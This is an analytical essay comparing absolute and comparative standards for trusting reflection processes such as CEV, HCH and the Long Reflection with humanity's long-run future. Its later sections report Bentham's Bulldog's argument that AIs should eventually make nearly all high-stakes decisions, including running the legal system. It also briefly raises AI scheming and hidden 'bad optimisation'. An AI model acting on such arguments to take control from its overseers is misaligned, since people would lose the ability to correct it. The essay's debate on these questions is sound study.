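# Absolute and Comparative Standards for Entrusting the Long-Run Future to a Reflection Process

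## Reflection processes and the two standards for trusting them

A reflection process is a procedure for improving judgements about values and large decisions over time. It can be carried out by people, AI systems, or both together. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several for working out what humanity should do with the long-run future, where some choices may be irreversible. Someone must first decide whether to let a process settle that question.

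The choices at stake include how to use the resources of space and which minds to create. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) uses two rival views in population ethics to show how much these choices matter. Totalism ranks populations by their total welfare, so the best world might hold an enormous number of barely happy lives. Critical-level theories count an extra life as good only if its welfare is above a certain level. The ideal world on a critical-level theory might hold something like 1% of the value a totalist thinks achievable, while the totalist's ideal world could be actively bad on the critical-level view. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses whether humanity should remain *Homo sapiens*, redesign itself, or perhaps create digital beings to take its place.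 He hopes people will make that choice deliberately and carefully.

Giving a process the authority to make such decisions is called delegation, or handoff. People disagree about the test a process must pass first. The absolute standard requires showing that the process will reach an acceptable outcome with at least some fixed probability. The comparative standard requires only that we expect the process to do better than the best alternative actually available.

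### The main candidates

The oldest proposal here is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. CEV extends the idea beyond a single missing fact. A powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together, and would act where those extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one among 60%. If the extrapolation proves too chaotic,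 the attempt should fail visibly and safely. Yudkowsky meant CEV only as a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated volition could replace with some other procedure. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, likens CEV to John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and particular judgements until they fit together. Sarma adds that people need not end up agreeing about everything, since two people who each want an apple have no quarrel if there are two apples.

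CEV is one case of indirect normativity, which the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes as specifying an AI's values by reference to, for example, what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The alternative is to write the values down directly. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a compact version in *Indirect decision theory*. For any possible world *w*, define

*U(w)* = how good I would judge *w* to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

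The AI then picks the action with the highest expected *U*. Nobody, including the AI, knows what *U* is, so the AI has to act sensibly given its uncertainty about what the reflection would conclude. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) proposed what he believed was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously bring about something terrible. He did not think it was an adequate way to control AI.

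HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is Christiano's attempt to define a person's enlightened judgement precisely. In this definition, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as he would if he had the machine too. In effect, Hugh can consult copies of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. If someone asked him whether to settle a distant galaxy, he might pass on one question about the cost and another about what life there would be like. The copy who gets the second question could split it into questions about things like health and freedom. The copies pass their answers back up, and the original Hugh combines them.

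Because this definition refers to itself, it helps to build it in stages. Let *P* be an algorithm that predicts human answers. A reader's comment under Christiano's post on HCH sketches the recursion, which, written to match his definition, goes like this:

- *H*₀ is *P*'s prediction of what Hugh would answer alone.
- *H*₁ is *P*'s prediction of what Hugh would answer after consulting *H*₀.
- *Hₙ* is *P*'s prediction of what Hugh would answer after consulting *Hₙ*₋₁.

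HCH for that predictor is the limit as *n* grows. Each stage needs its own round of training, so a real system would have to stop at some finite stage. It also could not be more capable than the predictor it is built on. Christiano defined variants that replace the predictor with a reinforcement learner or a prediction market.

The Long Reflection relies on actual people deliberating for a very long time. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill proposed that humanity should first reduce the risk of extinction or permanent collapse to a very low level, and then work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible on a cosmic scale. Passages from Ord's book in *Reading List Preview* (2022) describe the aim as a final answer to which future would be best. If moral questions have true answers, that means the true one. Otherwise it means whatever people would converge on under ideal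 reflection or, if they would not converge, the best conciliation between the remaining views. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists estimates of the time needed, from "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years. In a 2018 interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill imagines 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, which he considers a tiny delay for a civilisation that may last billions of years. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he now presents the Long Reflection as one proposal for what a viatopia would look like, meaning a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, doubts that a lack of time to think is humanity's main problem, and proposes a long period of repairing human flaws.

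The most recent candidate is handoff to AI systems that reason about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog, the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, wants AIs that take moral arguments seriously and sometimes change their priorities because of them. He would hand over most critical decisions only after the AIs met six conditions:

- strong evidence that they are not secretly scheming;
- real aptitude for philosophy, which surveys of professional philosophers could help test;
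- willingness to keep revising their values;
- preferences that stay stable unless there is good reason to change them;
- enough intelligence for the decisions in question;
- a record of good lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company.

He suggests that the handover could happen gradually if digital minds were given political rights, since they might become so numerous that they made nearly all decisions. An episode of Forethought's podcast with him also covers elected AI representatives.

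### Advising, deciding and defining a goal

The processes in these proposals have different roles. A process can advise people who keep the final say, or it can make the decisions itself. It can also serve only to define an AI's goal, in which case nobody ever runs it.

In MacAskill's 2018 version of the Long Reflection, AI mainly gives advice. In Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), he considers a society whose obedient AIs already run the economy. He thinks telling them to figure out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do", even though he is sympathetic to the idea that there are moral facts. He would rather have the AIs do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create informative new moral experiences, while humans judge what is right and wrong. He allows that decisions could pass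 from humans to AIs gradually, maybe over a very long time. His disagreement with Bentham's Bulldog is therefore partly about timing. Bentham's Bulldog also wants a period in which people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI, but he would ultimately have AIs make nearly every important decision, which he says would eventually mean giving them control of the legal system.

In Christiano's *U(w)*, the reflection appears only inside a definition, and the AI acts on its best estimate of the result. Nobody has to reflect for 10,000 years, but the scheme can fail in two ways. The idealised reflection might reach a bad conclusion, or it might reach a good one that the AI estimates badly. Anyone judging such a scheme needs to count both risks, because even a perfect definition does little good if the AI acts on a bad estimate.

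In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano suggests having the idealised reflection rate the AI's possible actions instead of whole possible worlds. People might have to change greatly to evaluate something as large and complex as a world, whereas actions are "close to home". To guide an AI's actions, the reflection only has to be as wise as the AI. Christiano thinks a process that would take charge of the entire future must meet a much higher bar than one that works out the consequences of actions today.

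Some proposals could do more than one of these jobs. HCH can remain a definition of good judgement, but a finite approximation of it could answer people's questions, and it would make decisions if someone connected its answers directly to actions. CEV begins as a definition, but what the AI extrapolates can rewrite the AI, so in practice CEV makes decisions. Yudkowsky considers adding a human "Last Judge" who would look at the extrapolated outcome and either approve or veto it. Humans would have only this one veto, at the start.

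### Stating the standards

The two standards apply most directly to processes that decide, and to AIs acting on a goal that a process defines. Let

- *g* be the probability that delegating to the process leads to an acceptable outcome;
- *t* be a fixed threshold, such as 0.95;
- *b* be the probability that the best available alternative leads to an acceptable outcome.

The absolute standard is met when *g* ≥ *t*, and the comparative standard when *g* > *b*. These probabilities are degrees of confidence, because humanity is unlikely to hand over its future often enough for anyone to estimate *g* from past handoffs. The absolute standard also requires someone to show that *g* is high enough, while the comparative standard, as defined here, requires only an expectation.

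An acceptable outcome is a future above some floor of value, and people dispute where the floor should be. Suppose a process has a 96% chance of avoiding catastrophe but only a 10% chance of reaching a near-best future, one that achieves most of the possible value. If the required probability *t* is 0.95, the process passes when the floor is avoiding catastrophe and fails when the floor is a near-best future. Two people can therefore hold the absolute standard and agree on every fact about a process, yet disagree about whether to use it.

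Here are four cases with invented numbers and *t* = 0.95.

| Case | *g* (process) | *b* (best alternative) | Absolute standard (*g* ≥ 0.95) | Comparative standard (*g* > *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | Not met | Met |
| B | 0.96 | 0.97 | Met | Not met |
| C | 0.98 | 0.70 | Met | Met |
| D | 0.40 | 0.55 | Not met | Not met |

Cases A and B show that neither standard implies the other. In case A, the process would double the chance of an acceptable future, but someone who holds the absolute standard still refuses it because a 40% chance of failure is too high. If the alternative is the only other option, refusing means accepting a 70% chance of failure. In case B, the process is very reliable, so it meets the absolute standard, but it fails the comparative standard because the alternative is slightly more reliable.

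Case A is more troublesome than case B. Under the absolute standard, clearing the threshold is necessary for delegation but not sufficient. In case B the standard therefore permits delegation without recommending it, and one can take the better alternative. In case A one standard recommends delegation and the other forbids it. So the practical dispute is about processes for which *b* < *g* < *t*, which are better than the alternative but short of the threshold.

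Which standard is stricter depends on the alternative. If *b* is below *t*, any process that reaches *t* also beats *b*, so the absolute standard is stricter. If *b* is at least *t*, any process that beats *b* also reaches *t*, so the comparative standard is at least as strict. With a threshold of 0.95, the absolute standard is stricter unless the alternative is already very safe.

The analysis so far treats outcomes as either acceptable or not. If it also matters how good a future is, the comparative test should compare expected values, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. This can reverse the verdict in case A. Suppose futures are rated on a scale where 0 is worthless, 20 is the floor and 100 is the best achievable. If the process has a 60% chance of a future worth 25 and otherwise yields 0, its expected value is 15. If the alternative has a 30% chance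 of a future worth 90 and otherwise yields 0, its expected value is 27. The process is twice as likely to clear the floor but is still the worse choice. Even raising *g* to 0.96, enough to meet the absolute standard, would raise the process's expected value only to 24, so with graded outcomes a process can meet the absolute standard and still be worse than an alternative that falls far short of it.

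A process can also pass the comparative standard while failing the absolute one. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world optimised for a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of one optimised for the right values, and that a world nobody steers by any moral view would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. Together, these guesses put the unsteered world below 1% of the value of the best one. A process with a 5% chance of the best world and a 95% chance of a worthless one would then beat a guaranteed unsteered world in expected value, though it would fail any ordinary absolute threshold. This result depends heavily on the guesses. It also depends on whose values set the scale, since a future that a totalist scores at 90 could get a negative score from a critical-level theorist.

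## The case for requiring a process to be shown reliably good

Few people would hand the future to a process with a 95% chance of a worthless world, even if its expected value beat every alternative. The absolute standard turns that reluctance into a rule. The case for it has four premises:

1. Delegating the long-run future cannot be undone.
2. The stakes are very large.
3. The people making the decision are poor judges of their own competence, and so of whether a process is any good.
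4. A process can be better than a bad alternative and still probably end in disaster.

The absolute standard is supposed to follow from these.

### Irreversibility and stakes

A commenter on Dai's post about the Long Self-Correction, his proposed period for repairing human flaws, compares two decisions. In the first, a high-school student chooses to become a doctor to make their parents proud, trains for more than ten years, and hates the job within a month. The student has lost years to a mistake but can still quit. In the second, humanity decides that it values happiness and sends out self-replicating probes to convert the whole universe into pleasure-producing matter, leaving nobody to notice if the decision was wrong.

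MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Better Futures* that the first wave of space settlement might claim essentially all the resources anyone could ever reach, so whatever rule divides them could last forever.

Some handoffs can be reversed. A board that lets an AI system run a company, for example, can dismiss it. Humans who keep control can also make irreversible choices, such as locking in values they have never examined. Irreversibility is therefore a reason against any option that rules out the others, and it is a reason to refuse to delegate only if refusing keeps the choice open.

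High stakes support a fixed threshold less than they seem to. Multiplying the value of every outcome by a billion leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. Higher stakes make it worse to choose a bad process, but also worse to turn down a good one. Justifying a fixed threshold by the stakes therefore requires a reason to treat a risk of disaster differently from the loss of an equally large chance of benefit.

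MacAskill mentions a possible reason to require reliability. He argues that we should hope for a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction over a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. But he adds that someone could hope for the gamble and still think it wrong to take it, because it may be very wrong to run large risks on behalf of other people. Anyone who believes this has a reason to refuse a risky process even when its expected value is higher than the alternative's. The reason is much weaker if refusing exposes the same people to a larger risk.

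The process with a 95% chance of a worthless world shows that the fourth premise is true. But this premise supports refusing a process only if there is a third option, such as waiting for a better process without making an acceptable future less likely. So the argument needs a fifth premise, that such an option exists.

### Poor judges of competence

Another comment under Dai's post illustrates the third premise with an analogy. Someone must find the prime factors of an enormous number, using any method they endorse. After a century of computing they have found only 2 and 7, so they guess that whatever remains is prime, but a hint reveals a factor they missed. The person giving the hints then hypnotises them into believing that the answer is 2 × 2, and they thank that person for the information. A process can have its user's full endorsement and still miss something crucial, or fail to distinguish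 helpful information from harmful.

A reply in the thread questions the analogy. A number has the same prime factors whatever method anyone uses to find them. But on a broadly Humean view, where values come from the attitudes of the person who holds them, the output of the reflection *is* the goal, and there is no further answer to get right. Someone with this view can still want proof that a process is reliable, but the proof would have to show that the person really endorses the process and that nothing has corrupted it.

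Poor judgement matters on either view, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how much. Suppose 10% of proposed processes have a 90% chance of reaching an acceptable outcome, the other 90% have only a 10% chance, and the best alternative has a 30% chance. The assessors approve 90% of the good processes, but they also mistakenly approve 30% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals they approve 90 good ones and 270 bad ones, so an approved process is good only a quarter of the time. Its chance of reaching an acceptable outcome is

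0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30,

which is no better than the alternative. If the assessors mistakenly approve only 5% of the bad processes, the figure rises to about 0.63.

This is a good argument for demanding strong evidence but a weak one for a fixed threshold, because someone who holds the comparative standard can make the same calculation and discount the assessors' approval just as heavily. Bad assessors may also wrongly conclude that a process has passed the absolute test, or that existing institutions are safer than they are.

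### How good is "reliably good"?

People who want a process to be reliably good can mean very different things. Christiano's "not terrible" bar from 2012 is low, because it rules out only goals that are *obviously* dangerous. The goal he proposed shows how much that allows. It uses a large amount of data on how a particular person's brain responds to inputs, and defines a model as the simplest mathematical description that fits the data. With enough data, this model might be an emulation of the person, though nobody needs to find it or run it. *U* is then whatever utility function the model would eventually write down if it were in a simulated room with an unlimited computer.

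Nothing in this recipe is obviously terrible. But if the simplest description that fits the data described something other than the person, *U* would come from that instead, and the AI would still pursue *U*. A goal can meet the bar and still have a substantial chance of disaster if the danger is hard to see.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, from whom Christiano took the term "indirect normativity", sets a higher standard. He thinks the design of a superintelligence must be reliable enough for the system to recognise its own failings, though it does not have to be optimal. If the foundations are sound, the system can repair the rest. He worries more about catastrophic error than about perfecting every detail because the universe contains so many resources that a future could waste some and still have plenty, and because a system that starts out approximately right might home in on the right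 destination by itself.

Bostrom expects errors in some components to matter less than errors in others. AIs with quite different initial beliefs would probably agree after seeing enough evidence, although one that began with zero credence in an infinite universe could never learn that the universe is infinite. A bad decision theory, the rule an AI uses to choose actions, is more dangerous. An AI that gives in to blackmail might see the advantage of being an agent that never gives in only after it has received a credible threat. A process that corrects itself therefore has to be right from the beginning about whatever it will use to find its mistakes.

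The near-best floor is much higher. In an essay of *Better Futures* written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future has at least 90% of its value, and a "mostly-great" future at least 50%. Extinction counts as 0 and the best feasible future as 1. The value of any other future *F* is the probability *p* that makes these two options equally good:

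- *F* for certain;
- a chance *p* of the best feasible future, and extinction otherwise.

A future worth 0.3 on this scale could still be wonderful to live in. The essay imagines a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war, little suffering and a restored natural world, then lists single errors that could still lose most of the available value. The people might stay in one solar system when they could have filled a galaxy. They might treat digital minds as property, or give them full voting rights and lose something distinctively valuable about human control. They might fill the universe with blissful beings who have no friendships or knowledge, which would be a disaster if those things matter in themselves, or choose rich and varied lives instead, which would be a waste if only conscious experience matters. The essay concludes that often no option comes out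 well on most reasonable moral views.

A toy model shows how one error can do so much damage. Suppose the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03. The 99.9th-percentile future, which stands in for the best feasible one, is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.6% of futures in the model are at least half as good as that one, and about 0.2% come within 10% of it.

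The model assumes that the factors are independent and that one very low score makes the whole outcome bad. More importantly, the essay's percentages describe how rare great futures are if nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome. A good reflection process would involve that extra effort, so the percentages are not estimates of its chance of success. They may be more informative about the alternative, an unguided future. If great futures rarely happen by default, a minimum standard high enough to exclude most processes will also exclude an unguided future.

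The near-best floor also conflicts with Bostrom's first reason for tolerating imperfection. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if value keeps growing in proportion to resources, a mostly-great future must use almost all of them for something very specific, which would leave much less room for waste. Bostrom's second reason could still hold, but only if self-correction were extremely dependable. Suppose a process starts with ten independent flaws, any of which would lose most of the value. If it finds and fixes each one with 95% probability, it has only about a 60% chance of fixing all ten. To have a 95% chance of fixing them all, it would need to fix each one with about 99.5% probability.

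MacAskill uses these thresholds to think about priorities, and he says they have no special significance. On his scale, going from 10% to 20% of the best feasible value is worth as much as going from 45% to 55%. So his argument gives a reason to care about reaching a much better future, but anyone who wants to forbid delegation below a particular threshold needs another reason for choosing that threshold.

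### Showing that a process is correct, or only that nothing bad is steering it

In an exchange about Christiano's research agenda, a critic described two ways to become confident that a process of deliberation is reliable. The first is to work out what good reasoning is, define it formally, and show that a particular algorithm approximates it. The second is to treat the process as a black box and show that it produces nearly the same distribution of results as a group of people would if they deliberated over a question in an ideally safe and supportive environment.

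In Christiano's view, an aligned AI needs to be competent and to help humans stay in control while they reflect however they like, but it does not need to share the values they would have after reflection. So he hoped to show something narrower, that deliberation could become smarter without introducing "bad" optimisation, meaning some part of the process that pushes towards an end people would not want. He admitted that both properties are hard to formalise, but thought the narrower one looked easier.

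Christiano gave the example of a toaster. Suppose an engineer who is less capable than you in every way builds you one. You watch the whole job to make sure there are no tricks, then check that it makes toast. It seems perfectly reasonable to use it, even though you have no philosophical theory of toaster design. Christiano asked why a textbook on relativity, or a program for solving logic problems, should be different.

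The critic answered that our long experience with toasters and textbooks suggests they don't much change where human deliberation ends up. We have no comparable experience with meta-execution, Christiano's scheme for building up long deliberation from short pieces of imitated human work. Hearing an argument changes people's minds in ways they can't fully write down, and the scheme discards those changes after each piece. We might therefore learn little about its behaviour over a thousand years from watching it for an hour. A subtle mistake in a textbook is fairly harmless today, but in a world with other superintelligent AIs, one of them could exploit it.

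Removing bad optimisation protects people from being steered somewhere terrible, but not from honest mistakes. A group of well-meaning reasoners could still settle on the wrong population ethics and lose nearly everything. Christiano's narrower target makes sense for a process that helps people who remain in charge, because they can keep looking for mistakes. A process that will decide permanently needs an argument that its conclusions will be right, or at least that it will keep correcting them.

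### Dai's eight flaws

Dai gives the most detailed support for the premise about poor judges. In July 2026, he published a list of eight human flaws, claiming that humans "aren't safe" and so cannot safely build powerful AIs, oversee them, or supply the values for them to follow.

1. People have no workable moral framework. Theories based on consequences, on duties and on virtues all have serious problems.
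2. People are bad at philosophy and at long-term strategy.
3. They don't realise how bad they are. Dai's examples include FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, and the early Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on AI safety. He says both tried to maximise their impact while taking their own competence for granted.
4. Morality in practice is a kind of status game, which in most places discourages careful strategy and philosophy.
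5. Much of what motivates people is zero-sum, such as power and status, but hardly anyone discusses this openly when planning for the long-term future.
6. People are easy to manipulate with flattery, plausible philosophical arguments, infatuation, hero worship or spirituality. They can also go off the rails this way without anyone's help.
7. People don't understand what philosophy is, so they don't know how to fix many of these problems even in principle.
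8. People don't see how flawed they are, or how the problems of human and AI safety interlock, and so they expect too much from partial solutions.

Dai says he chose flaws that seem hard to fix even with help from AI or enhanced intelligence. More thinking time gives people with these flaws longer to make the same mistakes, and a plausible bad argument from the first century of reflection might shape everything they think in the second. An aligned AI could offer better arguments, but people would still have to tell the good ones from the merely persuasive ones. If the seventh flaw is real, they also don't know what to ask the AI to improve. Dai treats the belief that it is enough for AIs to be aligned with humans, or willing to accept human correction, as an instance of the eighth flaw. He had already considered several routes in *The argument from philosophical difficulty* (Dai 2019), from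 gaining much more philosophical knowledge before developing further technology to working out how philosophy itself works and programming that into an AI, and found none of them easy.

He is hopeful only because humanity has apparently made what he calls mysterious progress on these flaws over a very long time. He wants to preserve the conditions for that progress, and to give nobody the power to derail it permanently, until people can "rightly justify" reshaping the universe. This condition is absolute, so a process could not meet it merely by being better than the alternative.

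The comments under Dai's post include several objections to the list. The longest is from a commenter who rejects the idea that morality is a research problem with a true answer that existing theories have failed to find. The commenter argues that morality is the set of rules that helped tribes survive, and that philosophers' theories all have problems because they are rough summaries of those rules. The commenter thinks Dai should instead list the specific questions that people must answer before doing anything irreversible. This would make the task more manageable, but people would still need to be cautious, because someone would have to answer the questions and judge whether the answers were good enough.

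The same commenter suspects that the status game is useful. A society that gave its highest status to philosophers might get very little done, and people's willingness to defer to institutions, even ones that produce mediocre work, may help hold society together. If so, fixing some of the flaws Dai identifies could do serious damage. The commenter thinks the real bottleneck is large-scale coordination, which Dai mentions only in parentheses.

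Commenters read FTX in two other ways. One is that it was fraud plus bad incentives and had little to do with philosophical overconfidence. The other is that it proves we *do* have a workable moral framework, since following ordinary rules would have prevented it. Both readings have some force, and FTX is weak evidence for a claim about the whole species. But the claim has better evidence. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and that it often wasn't obvious that these things were wrong, even to the victims.

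Ord, who also took part in the discussion, was very sympathetic and said he hadn't explicitly thought about many of these flaws when he wrote *The Precipice*. But he wasn't sure how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. This is a problem for anyone who wants an absolute standard of philosophical competence. There are no philosophers more competent than humans to measure people against, and without some such measure it is unclear what would count as meeting the standard.

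### Ord's exception for unavoidable risks

In the same thread Ord says that people in the Long Reflection should delay dangerous technologies until they could be sure that the risk was low "or that it can't be avoided", or until they had found a low-risk version. They would then adopt the ones they judged worth having. Ord wants to delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading humanity across the galaxy. Meanwhile people could use narrower and safer tools, like Wikipedia and theorem provers. He complains that critics such as the economist Robin Hanson attack a straw man, in which the Long Reflection bans everything new until someone proves it safe.

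Most of this is an absolute standard applied to risk. The exception for unavoidable risk is different, because to know whether a risk is avoidable, one has to look at the other options. Using *g*, *b* and *t* as before, one way to apply Ord's condition to delegation is to approve a process if either

- *g* ≥ *t*, or
- no available option reaches *t*, and *g* > *b*.

For any process below the threshold, this rule has the same result as the comparative standard. If *g* is below *t* but above *b*, then *b* is also below *t*, so no available option reaches the threshold and the rule allows the process. If *g* is no higher than *b*, the rule excludes the process. On this reading, the exception settles the practical dispute between the two standards in favour of the comparative one.

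Ord's condition can still be very cautious, because waiting is usually an option. If people could expect a much safer process in a century, and could get through the century safely, the risk of delegating today is avoidable and they should delay. One could also read the exception more narrowly, as covering only dangers that will arrive whatever anyone decides. But even to apply the narrow version, people have to predict what happens if they refuse to delegate, which the plain absolute standard never requires.

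### The objection that nothing has ever passed

One commenter asks Dai how anyone would know when humans are safe. Another suggests building a mathematical model of the tension between technology and society's ability to control it, testing the model against history, and calling humanity safe once the model stops behaving chaotically. The second commenter concedes that without such a model, nobody could know in any absolute sense. The first had suspected that the answer would be "never", and says this makes the idea a "non-starter".

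The objection is hard to dismiss, because human government has a terrible record by any demanding measure. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that, on many moral views, the world is now in a moral catastrophe, though the views differ on which one. An environmentalist may point to mass extinction, a socialist to extreme inequality, and an opponent of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves emphasise the tens of billions of farmed animals that live in misery every year. If the floor is a near-best future and the threshold is 0.95, nobody could have justified giving permanent authority to any government that has ever existed.

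A defender of the absolute standard can accept this. No government has ever had irrevocable control of the entire future, so none has needed to meet the standard. It is a standard for granting that power, to humans as much as to AIs. Dai applies it consistently, since he doesn't want humans in their current state to reshape the universe either. Under his position, the right course is clear as long as everyone can delay granting that power.

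The minimum standard could also be lower. Another commenter thinks that humanity learns by trial and error and mainly has to avoid mistakes it can't recover from. Keeping errors small and slow enough to correct may be much easier than fixing human nature, and the required reflection should then happen by default. Human institutions have done fairly well by that standard. For example, many countries abolished slavery after centuries of it, although the commenter expects biodiversity loss to be permanent. An AI process could meet the same standard without anyone proving its moral conclusions correct, as long as people could reverse its decisions in practice.

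A lower floor is risky, because a society can keep every error correctable in principle and never correct the important ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people might engineer their own preferences until they were thoroughly satisfied with a mediocre future. Nobody would then complain, so nobody would look for the error. But they also warn that a society obsessed with avoiding moral mistakes might become so paranoid and controlling that it stifled the freedom and openness it needs to make progress.

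So the objection defeats the most demanding version of the absolute standard as a general rule for action, but not a test of whether errors remain correctable. But if every available option includes some irreversible step, for instance because a rival is about to take one, every option fails that test, and the absolute standard gives no basis for choosing among them.

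## The case for requiring only that a process beat the alternatives

Economists argued over a similar choice of standard in the 1960s. Kenneth Arrow claimed in 1962 that a market economy would invest too little in invention. Harold Demsetz replied in *Information and Efficiency* (1969) that Arrow was comparing real markets with an ideal that no real institution could match. He called this the "nirvana" approach and recommended a "comparative institution" approach, in which people choose between arrangements that could exist. A market that falls short of the ideal might still be the best option, because a government agency would fall short too. Farmer Hayek's blog post *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015) presents the article as a criticism of policy analysis in general, with Arrow as the example.

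Demsetz thought the nirvana approach made people prone to three fallacies, which the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) quotes. Each has a counterpart in arguments about reflection processes.

- **The grass is always greener.** People see a flaw in one option and assume that another option will do better. Someone might point out that an AI could get population ethics wrong and conclude that humans should decide, without asking how likely humans are to get it right.
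- **The free lunch.** People forget that getting closer to the ideal costs something. More proof that an AI is reliable would be valuable, but collecting it takes time, and other things can go wrong meanwhile.
- **The people could be different.** People judge an institution as if human nature were easy to change. A plan in which humans keep control and follow the best moral advice will fail if they ignore advice they dislike.

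Demsetz's approach works best when people have already seen the options in operation. By 1969 both governments and private firms had long funded research, but nobody has ever entrusted the long-run future to a reflection process. Comparing such processes therefore means guessing how an untried one would behave, and anyone who imagines it at its best is using the nirvana approach again.

### Comparing without an ideal

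The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen makes a similar case about justice in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He thinks that theorists such as Rawls have put too much effort into describing perfectly just institutions, when people need a way to compare the arrangements open to them. According to the political theorist Valentini, Sen claims that people can make these comparisons without a description of perfect justice, and that such a description wouldn't be enough to let them do so.

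The philosopher Frances Kamm, in *Sen on Justice and Rights*, gives Amartya Sen's analogy for comparing options without a description of the ideal. We can tell whether a particular Picasso is worse than a particular Van Gogh without knowing what the perfect picture would be. Nor would a description of the ideal be enough to rank flawed options, because they can fall short in different ways. Suppose a future matched the best possible one in every respect except that its digital minds were not conscious. On many moral views it would be nearly worthless, and a future much less like the ideal but full of conscious people would be better.

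Nobody knows what the best future is, but if Sen is right, people can sometimes tell that one reflection process is better than another without knowing what either should conclude. For example, if two deliberations are identical except that a dictator can bribe the participants in one, the other is better.

In Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), a critic replies that comparisons still need an ideal theory behind them, because people have to decide how to weigh different principles of justice and whether to sacrifice one generation for a more just society in the long run. Choosing a reflection process could raise a similar problem. An AI government might do better than human government for a hundred years and then settle permanently into a mediocre arrangement, while human government eventually reached a much better one. Anyone who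 compared only the first hundred years would choose wrongly. They could avoid this mistake by comparing whole futures, which requires estimating how likely each option is to lead to a very good outcome, but not describing what that outcome would be.

Incomplete rankings pose a harder problem. Kamm reports that Sen accepts such rankings, in which people can answer some questions about comparative justice but not all of them. Suppose a totalist expects a process to improve the future and a critical-level theorist expects it to make things worse. If nobody can settle which of them is right, nobody can say whether the process or human control is better. The comparative standard then doesn't permit delegation, and human control stays in place only because someone made it the default.

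### The argument for handing off to reflective AIs

Sen wants people to remove injustices they can already recognise instead of pursuing perfect justice. Bentham's Bulldog uses a comparative test for a much more ambitious purpose, since he hopes that handoff will lead to a near-best future. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. AIs could become better than people at making high-stakes decisions, because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster.
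2. If people keep control, the future will probably be far worse than it could be.
3. AIs that reflect on ethics are more likely than people to find the right values, or a good compromise if there are no right values, and to act on them.
4. Handoff only has to be better than the alternative.
5. So people should hand most high-stakes decisions to such AIs once the AIs are ready.

On virtue, he argues that evolution shaped humans without regard for morality, whereas developers can build AIs with moral aims, so he sees much less of a limit on how compassionate or honourable an AI could be. He suspects he would already prefer the decisions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough to do the job, though he thinks it isn't. Intelligence matters because some of the hardest decisions ahead are not moral ones. People might have to divide space so that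 rivals don't burn its resources in competition, or stop small groups from threatening civilisations that span galaxies. Some threats might also develop faster than any human could respond.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the second premise holds even if people aren't wicked, because they mostly don't try to work out what is best. Almost all sentient beings are wild animals, yet most decisions give their welfare no weight, and he thinks this is because most people have never considered the question. He doubts that better moral advice would fix this, since people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. He also argues that people tend to make the moral changes they mind least, so the errors left for AIs to find are likely to be ones that people especially resist correcting.

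MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, are also pessimistic about the default, but they consider whether groups with very different moral views might reach a near-best future by compromise and trade. If such groups could, the default's failure would be a reason to improve human bargaining as well as a reason to entrust the future to a reflection process.

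The support for the third premise is more tentative. In a follow-up, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog gives "maybe 60% odds" that it is possible, at least in principle, to create AIs that get the important moral questions right. He adds that AIs that failed would probably still be closer to the right answers than humans are. Someone who required a 95% chance of a near-best future would reject a proposal with 60% odds, unless they had further evidence that the particular AIs on offer were among the successes. But because of the second claim, someone who only wanted an improvement on human judgement might accept the proposal even if the AIs never solved ethics.

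The fourth premise appears in Bentham's Bulldog's answer to the worry that AIs pursuing the good might create a world that people find alien. He replies that the default future will probably be bad in many ways, so handoff "must only beat the alternative". He also denies that human control would keep the future familiar, because values change over long periods unless someone locks them in. We would not want the ancient Egyptians to have locked in theirs. If nobody locks values in, the ones that last may be the ones that spread most efficiently.

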